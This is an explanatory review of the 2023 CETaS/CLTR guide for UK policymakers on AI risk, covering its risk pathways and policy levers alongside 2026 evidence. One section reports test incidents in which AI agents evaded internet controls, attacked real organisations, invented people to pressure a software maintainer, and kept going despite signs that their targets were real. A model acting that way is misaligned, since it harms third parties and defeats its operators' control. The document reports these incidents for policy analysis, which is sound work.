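# "Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk": the 2023 CETaS and CLTR guide for UK policymakers

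## What the guide is, who wrote it and why it appeared in August 2023

*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk: A guide for UK policymakers*, by Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, is a 46-page briefing paper on how the UK government should understand and respond to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published it in August 2023 jointly with another British organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). Its core is a map of risks, arranged by the stage of an AI system's life at which they arise, with policy measures for each stage. The paper came out three months before the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety, and the authors hoped it would inform the government's priorities for that meeting.

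### The document and its authors

The guide reports no new data and relies on existing literature. Its 97 footnotes cite journal articles, government documents, newspaper reports and a few blog posts. The authors call their framework "evidence-based", which here means that published work supports the claim that a given risk exists. Their examples show how something could go wrong, but seldom how often it does. Some of the literature is their own, including earlier CETaS reports and a proposal by two of the five authors for AI developers to share information with government. This is ordinary practice for a think-tank paper, but it means that some of the sources are not independent.

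CETaS is a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, whose mission is to inform British security policy. The Turing's Defence and Security Programme supported the research. CLTR is an independent think tank that works with governments on resilience to extreme risks. CLTR's *Paper launch*, the web post that announced the guide, credits both organisations and reproduces most of the summary. One PDF on the CETaS website still has "Draft for review" on its cover.

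Ardi Janjeva and Rosamund Powell were research associates at CETaS. Janjeva had worked on AI, intelligence tradecraft and investigatory powers. Powell had done ethics research elsewhere in the Turing and written a history of AI researchers' attitudes in the 1970s. Jess Whittlestone led CLTR's work on AI policy. She has a doctorate in behavioural science and had been deputy director of a Cambridge University programme on the future of AI. Nikhil Mulani had managed machine learning products and advised companies and governments on technology before moving into research on the most advanced AI systems. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, took part as a consultant to CLTR. He had been co-lead author of two widely read reports, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). The team combined specialists in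 national security and in possible catastrophes with at least one person trained in the ethics of systems already in use. These groups often disagree about which AI risks deserve attention, and the guide is partly an attempt to write something they could all endorse.

### Britain's two positions on AI in 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, as Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. Janjeva and colleagues cite that report as a sign that AI had changed from a specialist field into something the public could try.

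ChatGPT runs on a general-purpose model, also called a foundation model. The guide doesn't define the term, but the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) defines such models as trained on vast quantities of data and adaptable by developers to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier" model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), a briefing for a policy roundtable, records the government's definition for the summit as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Models therefore stop counting as frontier as the technology improves, and GPT-4, the best-known frontier model of 2023, stopped long ago. Seger contrasts both kinds with narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which does little other than predict the structure of proteins. The missing definitions are a weakness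 in the guide because several of its recommendations single out frontier systems, and a company cannot tell whether a rule applies to it unless "frontier" is defined.

The document just quoted, a White Paper (a statement of policy presented to Parliament) of 29 March 2023, set out the government's formal policy on AI. Ministers intended to create no new AI regulator and, at first, to pass no new AI law. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles in their own sectors: AI systems should work safely and withstand attack; regulators should be able to learn enough about how a system works to judge it; systems should not discriminate unlawfully or produce unfair results in markets; it should be clear who is responsible for them; and people harmed by an AI decision should be able to challenge it.

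The principles had no legal force, although ministers expected eventually to require regulators by law to have regard to them. Regulators were to focus on how people used AI, not on the underlying technology, because a chatbot summarising a long article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. The UK Government also warned that giving too much responsibility to the developers of foundation models would hamper innovation.

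Within two months the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, was talking about AI differently. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats" (UK Government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). A week later dozens of experts warned that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons could. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, and the UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited that warning. Five days later, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He promised £100 million for an expert taskforce and said the three companies would give early or priority access to their models for safety research. When the guide appeared, officials were preparing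 for the summit, to be held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November (UK Government, *About the AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023).

The government had declined to legislate in March, but by June it wanted the UK to be the home of AI safety regulation. Janjeva and colleagues attribute the gap between these positions to the lack of an agreed way to understand and categorise AI risks. Experts disagreed about which risks to prioritise. The guide contrasts this with climate science, where most specialists agree on the main dangers even when they differ over remedies. Janjeva and colleagues argue that when experts disagree, policymakers may put off useful measures, and the loudest voices, often from industry, may then shape policy to suit their own interests.

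The diagnosis is plausible, but it probably gives too much weight to confusion. The two positions overlapped more than the guide suggests. The White Paper had already mentioned existential risk as something a new central risk function would monitor, and the joint statement of May cited the White Paper as the government's approach. Ministers also had a political reason to hold both positions, since one served economic growth at home and the other influence abroad. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, later described the same split and attributed the light touch at home to the UK's enthusiasm for exploiting AI's opportunities. If that is right, a clearer map of risks would help officials choose measures, but it would not by itself make ministers want to regulate.

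Janjeva and colleagues pressed for speed, warning that further delay might allow AI risks to turn into widespread harm, or let fear of AI spread until people and organisations refused to adopt it and the country lost the benefits. They do not estimate how likely either outcome was. The second warning suited its readers, because ministers had made nearly the same argument in the White Paper, that without action on risk the public would not trust AI and so would be slow to use it. Pressure also came from Parliament. In the same month, as Seger recounts, a House of Commons interim report found that the government's non-statutory approach was already falling behind the pace of AI development and called for a tightly focused AI bill.

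### Five earlier frameworks and five barriers

Governments and international bodies had already produced several schemes for thinking about AI risk. Janjeva and colleagues picked out five they considered especially influential, one each from the European Commission, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

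| Framework | What the guide takes from it |
|---|---|
| OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems (2022) | Risk depends on more than data and models. It also depends on where people use a system, how competent they are and whether they can choose not to deal with it. |
| Draft EU AI Act (2021) | Legislation can enforce the rules, with bans on some applications and separate treatment for high-risk uses and general-purpose systems. |
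| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | AI can affect communities, organisations, society and the environment as well as individuals. Nobody can eliminate the risk, but practical tools can help people manage it. |
| Council of Europe primer on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (2021) | Assessors should weigh likelihood and severity, and ask who would suffer and when. Because such risks resist measurement, they need to repeat the exercise over a system's life. |
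| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Values and principles need to come with priority areas for policy. The authors call this the only truly global approach to AI ethics. |

"Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk" says officials can use these frameworks to identify the risks of a particular AI system and begin to judge how serious each one is. But hardly anyone had tested the frameworks in practice across countries, and more were on the way, so the guide predicted that they would start to contradict one another. It justifies adding another framework on the grounds that the earlier ones mostly help someone assess a system, whereas its own is meant to help a government decide when to step in.

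"Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk" argued that five barriers stood in the way of a more unified approach. Governments lacked institutions that could monitor technical progress over the long term, survive a change of government and act on their findings. Companies faced a race to the bottom, in which careful development could run against commercial incentives, so internal ethics teams would not be enough without enforcement. Industry also held much of the information and skill that officials needed to make rules with any authority. Within the AI community, people worried about current harms were at odds with people worried about distant ones. Advocates of rapid innovation were also at odds with advocates of caution.

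The last barrier was the technology's breadth. A general-purpose model can be used in many sectors, and it is "dual-use", meaning that the same capability can be used for harm as well as benefit. Janjeva and colleagues conclude that rules for each sector are necessary but insufficient, and that somebody must coordinate across all of them. This is their most direct challenge to the White Paper, which relied on sector regulators. The UK Government had partly conceded the point. It acknowledged that large language models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall squarely within any single regulator's remit, and it proposed central functions to monitor risks that cut across sectors. The remaining disagreement was over whether monitoring would be enough, or whether the companies building the models needed obligations of their own.

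### Old debates, and the difference between a risk and a harm

The dispute between people worried about AI's present risks and people worried about its future ones predates ChatGPT. Janjeva and colleagues point out that AI developers in 2023 were still citing fears that experts had raised by 1972, including cut-throat international competition, political misuse, loss of control and systems whose workings nobody could interpret. They draw on a historical article by their co-author Powell (2023), *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, which was then awaiting publication. It studies a 1972 conference at Lake Como in Italy, where ten researchers discussed the social implications of machine intelligence. John McCarthy and Donald Michie, two founders of the field, took part. Powell found that the participants raised ethical questions and predicted risks but put off acting on them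 to an uncertain future.

The guide draws two lessons from this history. The first is that people who build AI have tended to prefer forecasting risks and theorising about technical fixes to proposing policies that could make a difference now. The second is that groups with different outlooks have failed to form a common community, with divisions between near-term and long-term concerns and between engineers and specialists in policy, ethics and law. The first lesson fits the Lake Como meeting closely, but the evidence for it as a verdict on fifty years of debate is thin, since the guide cites only the one article. It takes little historical evidence to support the practical conclusion that anyone who names a risk, even a remote one, should also say what could reduce it and should not assume that the remedy will be technical.

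The authors then distinguish "risk" from "harm", which policy documents often use interchangeably. They use "risk" for something people face and "harm" for something people experience. The same phenomenon can be both. An algorithm that marks exams unfairly is a risk to next year's pupils and a harm to those whose grades it has already lowered, and Janjeva and colleagues count such pupils among the people whose views policymakers should seek. The distinction has a political purpose, because a government that speaks only of risk tends to plan for prevention and overlook people who need redress today, who are often among the most vulnerable. The authors admit that the boundary is "muddy" and promise only to use the words deliberately.

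Janjeva and colleagues approach existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, with the same concern in mind. Public attention to it had grown in the months before publication. They neither dismiss the idea nor build the guide around it. They argue that other ways of sorting risks are often more constructive, and that present harms, which they describe as largely unaddressed, can also reach a global scale. They sort risks by the stage at which they originate: design, training and testing; deployment and usage; or longer-term deployment and diffusion. A privacy breach can therefore be in the same category as misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its designers intended, because both can begin while developers are training a model.

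This arrangement lets both camps find their concerns on one page. But the authors say they do not try to quantify or compare risks, so a minister with money for only one programme would get little help in choosing it. They also leave sector-specific risks, such as those of lethal autonomous weapons or AI-enhanced medical devices, to further guidance.

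## Twelve ways the guide says AI can cause harm

A risk pathway is a way that people's actions, or failures to act, when building or using AI can lead to harm. Janjeva and colleagues set out twelve across three stages of an AI system's life. During design, training and testing, a model acquires its capabilities from the data its developers give it. Deployment and usage begins when other people can use the system, whether inside a finished product, through an interface that lets other developers adapt it, or by downloading the whole model. Longer-term deployment and diffusion is when AI becomes ordinary across society. At that stage, widespread use can cause harm by changing who holds power and people's incentives, even if no system fails and nobody misuses one.

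### The map and its limits

Nine of the pathways are fairly simple.

| Stage | Pathway | How harm can arise | Example in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | Data privacy | Developers train models on personal information without asking the people concerned, who can hardly find out what the data included. | Italy's privacy regulator investigated ChatGPT in March 2023. Service resumed within four weeks, after OpenAI changed how it presented its privacy policy. |
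| | Security vulnerabilities | Attackers steal a model or the knowledge needed to build one, extract its training data, or trick it into ignoring its instructions. | Researchers got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions, and found new methods when the first stopped working. |
| | Environmental cost | Developers train and retrain large models many times, and every run uses energy. | A 2018 essay traced the carbon, mining and water behind an Amazon Echo smart speaker. |
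| Deployment and usage | Accidents and irresponsible deployment | A system receives inputs it can't handle, pursues a goal slightly different from the intended one, or runs where nobody can properly monitor or control it. | AI-controlled traffic lights might fail at a congested junction in extreme weather (a hypothetical case). |
| | Tolerance for error | A public body adopts a method that is accurate enough for commerce and uses it where mistakes do serious damage. | A misdirected advert costs almost nothing. A wrong prediction that a benefit claim is fraudulent could cost someone support. |
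| Longer-term deployment and diffusion | Economy and employment | AI displaces workers while the people who own it grow richer. | Workers in poorer countries label graphic material, often for low pay, to make chatbots less toxic. |
| | Bias and discrimination | Models learn from data that reflects an unequal world, or meet people unlike those in the data, and repeat the unfairness on a large scale. | Police data over-represents some communities, and medical data under-represents others. |
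| | Geopolitical instability | States that expect a strategic advantage from AI race to get it and take larger risks with safety. | AI may leave US and Chinese leaders less time to defuse a crisis than leaders had in the Cold War. |
| | Concentration of wealth and power | Money buys computing power and data, which produce better models, which attract more users and yet more data. | High costs have moved the lead in deep learning research from universities to companies. |

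The other three are dangerous capabilities and misalignment (first stage), malicious use (second stage) and the erosion of epistemic security (third stage).

The examples vary in quality. The Echo essay is mostly about making and disposing of a consumer device, so it gives little idea of how much training a frontier model harms the environment. The labelling example shows bad working conditions in the AI industry, but the employment pathway is mainly about job losses. The privacy pathway opens by stating that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and that OpenAI trained it on a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. The only source for either figure is a post under the name E2Analyst on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. It is dated 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released the model. The privacy argument would hold even if both numbers were wrong,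 but a paper that calls its framework evidence-based should not have presented them as fact.

Janjeva and colleagues do not claim that the map is exhaustive, and they accept that some risks cut across the stages. They list bias under long-term diffusion, where its effects on society are most visible, but say it often begins in the training data. It can also begin at deployment, when an organisation uses a model on people who differ from those in the data. An official who took the table literally would look for bias too late. The table lists security under the first stage, but security problems can also appear later. Bing Chat was already a public product when researchers extracted its instructions.

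The authors neither measure nor rank the risks, so a leaked set of chatbot instructions gets about as much space as the creation of biological weapons. But they say the pathways can amplify one another, which is a large part of their case for acting at the earliest stage. For instance, a model is more useful to a fraudster if its developers release it without dealing with its ability to deceive.

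### Misalignment and the incidents of summer 2026

In 2023 developers could not reliably predict what their next general-purpose model would be able to do. "Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk" warns that training might produce dangerous abilities, such as hacking, developing weapons or manipulating people, although a footnote cites researchers who thought the evidence for sudden new abilities was overstated. There was also no known way to ensure that a model would do exactly what its designers intended, so a capable model might reach its goal in a way nobody wanted. The guide gives the hypothetical example of a medical system that looks for drugs to prevent cancer and selects ones that kill healthy cells as well as cancerous ones.

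A real example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI language model. OpenAI had fine-tuned it (trained it further on selected examples) to be helpful, harmless and truthful, but it still gave detailed advice on committing a robbery when a user asked. Researchers suggested that the examples had included too few harmful questions, so the model learned to be informative even when the information was dangerous. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where a model behaves well on its training examples but has learned a slightly different goal from the one its developers intended. The explanation is only a hypothesis. The case is also mild, because the model did what its user wanted and a person would have had to act on the advice before anyone came to harm.

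Three years later there were much stronger examples. By then developers were running models as agents, which pursue a task for hours or days and choose their own steps. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 7 September that over the summer agents had repeatedly gone beyond what their operators intended. Some had got round technical controls or reached real computer systems they were not supposed to touch. In one case hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days through a channel nobody had meant to give them. Others had tried to get people to do things in the real world, such as uploading malicious code.

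The best-known incident took place in July at OpenAI. OpenAI reported that during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then ran their own code on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

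Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in tests where a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models attacked real organisations. In July the company described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. It later changed its mind. Its researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the record after editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called the behaviour misaligned.

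The other models in these tests behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, and attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, although in most reruns it kept going. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic emphasises that none of its models pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done, but its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this serious.

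The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models but does not regulate them, had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear impossible to solve by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

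It is uncertain how far these events reflect everyday use. Narayan stressed that all the incidents reported by then had arisen in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that standard security measures would almost certainly have prevented them. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access, and it could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. The minister's description does not cover four more incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

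The incidents strongly support the guide's account of the mechanism. The agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks in ways their operators had not intended, which is what the invented cancer drug was meant to illustrate. In a follow-up investigation published in October, AISI (2026) likewise treated alignment failures as a contributing cause, alongside the weak security. The guide was less accurate about timing. Janjeva and colleagues expected developers to spot dangerous capabilities during testing, before those capabilities could do harm in society, but in 2026 agents reached the outside world during the tests themselves. They had also recommended that outside experts audit new models, and AISI was doing that kind of work when its incident happened.

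### Malicious use and the biology trial

Janjeva and colleagues divide malicious uses into threats to digital, political and physical security. As an example, they argue that people seeking biological weapons could use AI drug-discovery tools to design harmful substances, and automated laboratories to make and test them. Their sources, from 2020 and 2022, predate ChatGPT and concern specialised scientific software. Much of the debate has since turned to whether general-purpose chatbots could give untrained people the skills such work demands. By early 2026 AI companies and governments had named that possibility as one of the most important new risks to study.

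*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on the question, a randomised trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant on any single task.

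The models may still have helped. The group with AI had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it makes a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI rated its usefulness lower at the end than near the beginning.

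Results differ on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices solved biology problems on a computer, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The results probably differ because laboratory work depends on manual skill and judgement that people acquire through practice, so a model can explain a procedure without enabling someone to carry it out. Governments that rely on written tests alone may therefore overestimate the danger from novices.

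The trial only partially tests the guide's claim. Its participants had no expertise, whereas the specialised tools that worried Janjeva and colleagues would be most useful to people who already had some. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026, and developers had since released several stronger generations. Hong and colleagues say their result measures one period, and they call for more laboratory trials as models and their users improve.

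### Epistemic security and the evidence on persuasion

Epistemic security is a society's ability to act collectively on reliable information even when adversaries try to undermine it. Janjeva and colleagues list four threats to it from information technology: false information spreads more easily, people are distracted from important issues, closed groups form with poor standards of evidence, and bad actors can fake the signs people use to recognise a trustworthy source. They argue that AI systems that recommend or generate content could worsen all four. Democracies might become too polarised to keep their electorates informed, and authoritarian governments might gain better tools of control.

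The guide's example is the early campaign for the 2024 US presidential election. The Republican National Committee published AI-generated pictures of an imagined second Biden term, with an attack on Taiwan and martial law in American cities. The campaign of Ron DeSantis, a rival of Donald Trump for the Republican nomination, mixed real photographs of Trump and the public health official Anthony Fauci with fake ones. Janjeva and colleagues use the example to show that the threat does not come only from foreign states, and it supports that point. But it is not evidence that the pictures changed anyone's beliefs, let alone that they damaged the country's ability to make decisions.

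Later researchers have mostly studied a slightly different question, whether a chatbot can change a person's mind in conversation. The guide lists persuasion among the dangerous capabilities of its first stage, but these studies are also relevant to democracy. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters, some of whom were world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It was also more than three times as effective as canvassers at persuading participants to donate money they could have kept to Save the Children.

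AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were poor at identifying false claims. This supports the guide's concern about misinformation, since it suggests that people will not filter out a persuasive AI's errors.

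How far a determined propagandist could exploit this depends partly on the companies that supply the models. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. But instructing it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, and one OpenAI model refused almost every request to promote them.

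Most of the effect of a conversation also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the average shift from AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) concludes that the usual experiments on AI persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy. Most of them pay people to sit through an argument, which a chatbot cannot make its users do. In this eight-week experiment, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Their opinions moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation. The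 result concerns one policy and one chatbot, and a person who talks about politics with a chatbot every day might be easier to influence, but the setting is much closer to ordinary use than a paid debate.

Evidence from actual politics is scarce. Tadepalli (2026), in the November essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared outside them. Covert persuasion would be hard to detect, so its apparent absence is only weak evidence that it isn't happening. Political campaigns and influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, so lack of interest probably isn't the explanation. They may instead lack a way to get voters to spend 15 minutes arguing with an AI.

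## Why the guide wants early intervention, and the policies it proposes

Janjeva and colleagues want government to act on a risk at the stage where it first arises. For general-purpose models that is often during training, before anyone has decided what a model will do or who will use it. This was a real change of emphasis from the White Paper, in which the government had told regulators to concentrate on how people used AI.

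### The argument for acting early

The case for early intervention starts with how companies build AI products. One general-purpose model can underlie a legal assistant, a tutoring app and a customer-service line, so a fault in the model can affect all three. Janjeva and colleagues are concerned about unexpected capabilities, bias, surprising failures and models whose workings nobody can interpret.

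Janjeva and colleagues doubt that sector regulators could catch every AI risk. If models keep improving quickly, it may be impossible to predict every way they could cause harm in every sector, and rules written for healthcare or finance will miss some of them. Faults that developers leave in a model can also multiply and become harder to fix once people start using it. Lindy Cameron, then head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in July 2023 that without basic precautions early in development it would be much harder to "retrofit security". Janjeva and colleagues conclude that policy works best where a risk begins, and that a measure aimed at the source can deal with one specific risk without holding back useful innovation. They also want rules for particular sectors.

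The argument for early intervention is strongest for faults that every user inherits, such as poor security or an ability to write malicious code. It is weaker where the harm depends on the setting, such as when some uses can tolerate more error than others, because no test during training can show where people will use a model. If regulators can't foresee a harm, developers may not foresee it either. Early measures can address this by testing what a model is able to do, which doesn't require anyone to guess who will use it.

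There is some evidence that governments have tended to act late. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used language models to analyse an archive of AI laws, standards and other governance documents. It found that the documents mention risks most often in connection with deploying and monitoring a system, and less often in connection with collecting and processing data. The archive holds more than 1,000 documents, including most US federal AI laws enacted or proposed since 2020, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). The finding may therefore apply less to Britain, and counting mentions cannot show whether early rules work better than late ones.

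### The mitigation hierarchy

Janjeva and colleagues support their preference for prevention with a mitigation hierarchy, which ranks responses to harm from best to worst. They adapted it from Eco-Intelligent's *Mitigation Hierarchy* (2016), a blog post about environmental assessment with five tiers: avoid, minimise, rectify, reduce and offset. In the post's example, the owners of a factory that releases dust should first try to stop the dust completely, for instance by fitting equipment that traps it in the chimneys. If they can't, they should release less of it, and then limit the damage by planting trees or building taller chimneys. They should pay for conservation somewhere else only as a last resort.

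Specialists use slightly different versions. *FASTIPS No. 06* (2013), from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), has four tiers: avoidance, minimisation, restoration and offsetting. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI systems* (Leslie et al., 2022), which the guide also cites, applies the idea to AI and calls the tiers avoid, reduce, restore and compensate. For example, a government department could avoid harm from a system that predicts benefit fraud by not using it, or reduce harm by having staff check every accusation. If the system had already harmed people, the department could restore the payments it had withheld and compensate claimants for hardship that back payments could not undo.

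Leslie and colleagues link the tiers to the stages of a system's life. During design, every harm is only potential, so the relevant options are avoiding and reducing it. After deployment, all four tiers may be necessary at once. Leslie and colleagues also ask assessors to judge how far people could recover from each harm. For example, people can easily make up time spent correcting a record, while death is irreversible. Recoverability is a better reason for early action than the ranking alone, because it identifies the cases where prevention matters most. Janjeva and colleagues do not sort their risks this way.

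Policymakers can put prevention first without regulating training first. The department in the example could avoid all the harm at the deployment stage by declining to buy the system. The hierarchy supports acting before people are hurt, but officials need the separate argument about general-purpose models to justify intervening while developers are still building them.

### The case for adapting society instead

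Controls on developers may not hold for long. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide the route to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, it causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Governments worried about advanced AI have concentrated on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues call work on the last three "adaptation" and argue for more of it.

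The guide's main argument for early intervention is that training costs are falling. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, a company called Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price, and by 2024 about 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. A rule that covered every model above a fixed level of capability would eventually apply to small firms and perhaps individuals. Limiting the rule to the leading models would keep it manageable, but would let through models with older capabilities that are still dangerous.

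Safeguards also fail. Some developers release models without them, small teams can strip them out cheaply, and Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers. Blocking a capability can also take away its benefits. Blocking virology questions, for example, may hinder a terrorist but also hinders students and people working on cures.

Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation into avoiding, defending against and remedying harm. A company facing fraudulent emails written with AI could avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It could defend itself by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. It could remedy a successful theft by having already planted false documents among the real ones, so the thief would not know which to trust.

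Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central". They criticise people who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep society safe, although they accept that slower change can provide valuable time. The essay announces a new research organisation, so it mostly states a position rather than proving it.

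Janjeva and colleagues propose 25 policy levers, which are specific measures a government can use. Nine apply during an AI system's training, seven at deployment and nine over the longer term. They also say that policymakers should limit the damage when prevention fails. But most of the later levers measure AI or restrict it, and only a few, such as training public officials and redistributing income, would help society cope with it. For a guide about resilience, it is surprising that none of them would protect a hospital's computers or prepare a city to restart its power grid.

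The two approaches are compatible. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to controls on developers, and they recommend releasing models in stages so that society has time to prepare. The value of an early control therefore depends partly on how people use the extra time. A year's delay is much more valuable if the owners of vulnerable systems spend it repairing them.

### Three goals and 25 levers

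Janjeva and colleagues group their proposed policies under three goals: gaining visibility, promoting best practice, and rewarding or enforcing it. Visibility comes first because officials need information held by companies to judge which practices are safe. With that information, government can promote best practice with more authority. Once best practice is agreed, government has a clear standard to reward or enforce.

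Janjeva and colleagues acknowledge that companies often have little reason to disclose what they know. Government may therefore need some enforcement power early in the sequence, to get the information that the other steps depend on.

The 12 levers in bold in the table correspond to the nine headline recommendations. The levers outnumber the recommendations because one recommendation covers all three ways of measuring long-term trends, and another combines licensing, registration and liability.

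| Stage | Visibility and understanding | Best practice | Incentives and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | **Model reporting and information sharing**; third-party auditing; engagement with industry bodies | Risk-management guidelines for developers; model design standards; **privacy-preserving training and audits** | **AI assurance**; public research funding; **licensing or registration of developers** |
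| Deployment and usage | **Incident sharing**; AI bounties | **Checklists before deployment and monitoring after it**; public demonstrations and citizens' assemblies | **Red lines**; export controls; **legal liability** |
| Longer-term deployment and diffusion | **Measuring job displacement**; **evaluating global AI innovation**; **tracking public attitudes to AI** | **Watermarking and detection of AI-generated content**; competition-law exemptions for safety cooperation; public-sector skills | Investment screening; public computing resources; redistributive economic policies |

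AI assurance means audits, standards and assessments that give others grounds to trust a system. Bounties are rewards for outside researchers who find flaws and report them responsibly. Privacy-preserving training includes federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stay on separate devices or sites. The redistributive policies include "windfall clauses", under which the most successful AI companies would share exceptional profits.

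Janjeva and colleagues list export controls under deployment, which is odd because their example, the restriction on selling Arm's high-performance chip designs to China, limits who can train a powerful model in the first place. Public computing resources would make the industry less concentrated by helping more people train models, but this could work against another of the guide's aims. Janjeva and colleagues therefore add that users should have different levels of access and submit their models for review.

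The guide gives no costs, deadlines or order of priority for its recommendations, and it addresses them to "policymakers" without naming any department. It gives a survey of public attitudes, which the Turing had already helped to run, the same standing as a licensing regime that could take many years to build.

### How five of the levers would work

Model reporting would require developers to tell government what a model is for, what data and how much computing power they used to train it, and how it performs on standard tests. Developers could summarise this in a "model card", a short document published with the model, and officials could keep the cards in a central register. The idea comes partly from *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, in which Mulani and Whittlestone suggested a pilot between leading AI companies and the government's Office for AI. They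 argued that the government could not anticipate advances in AI capabilities. Reports would help with that, but they wouldn't give the recipients any power to stop a release. The guide also doesn't settle which body should receive the reports, and Britain had no AI regulator.

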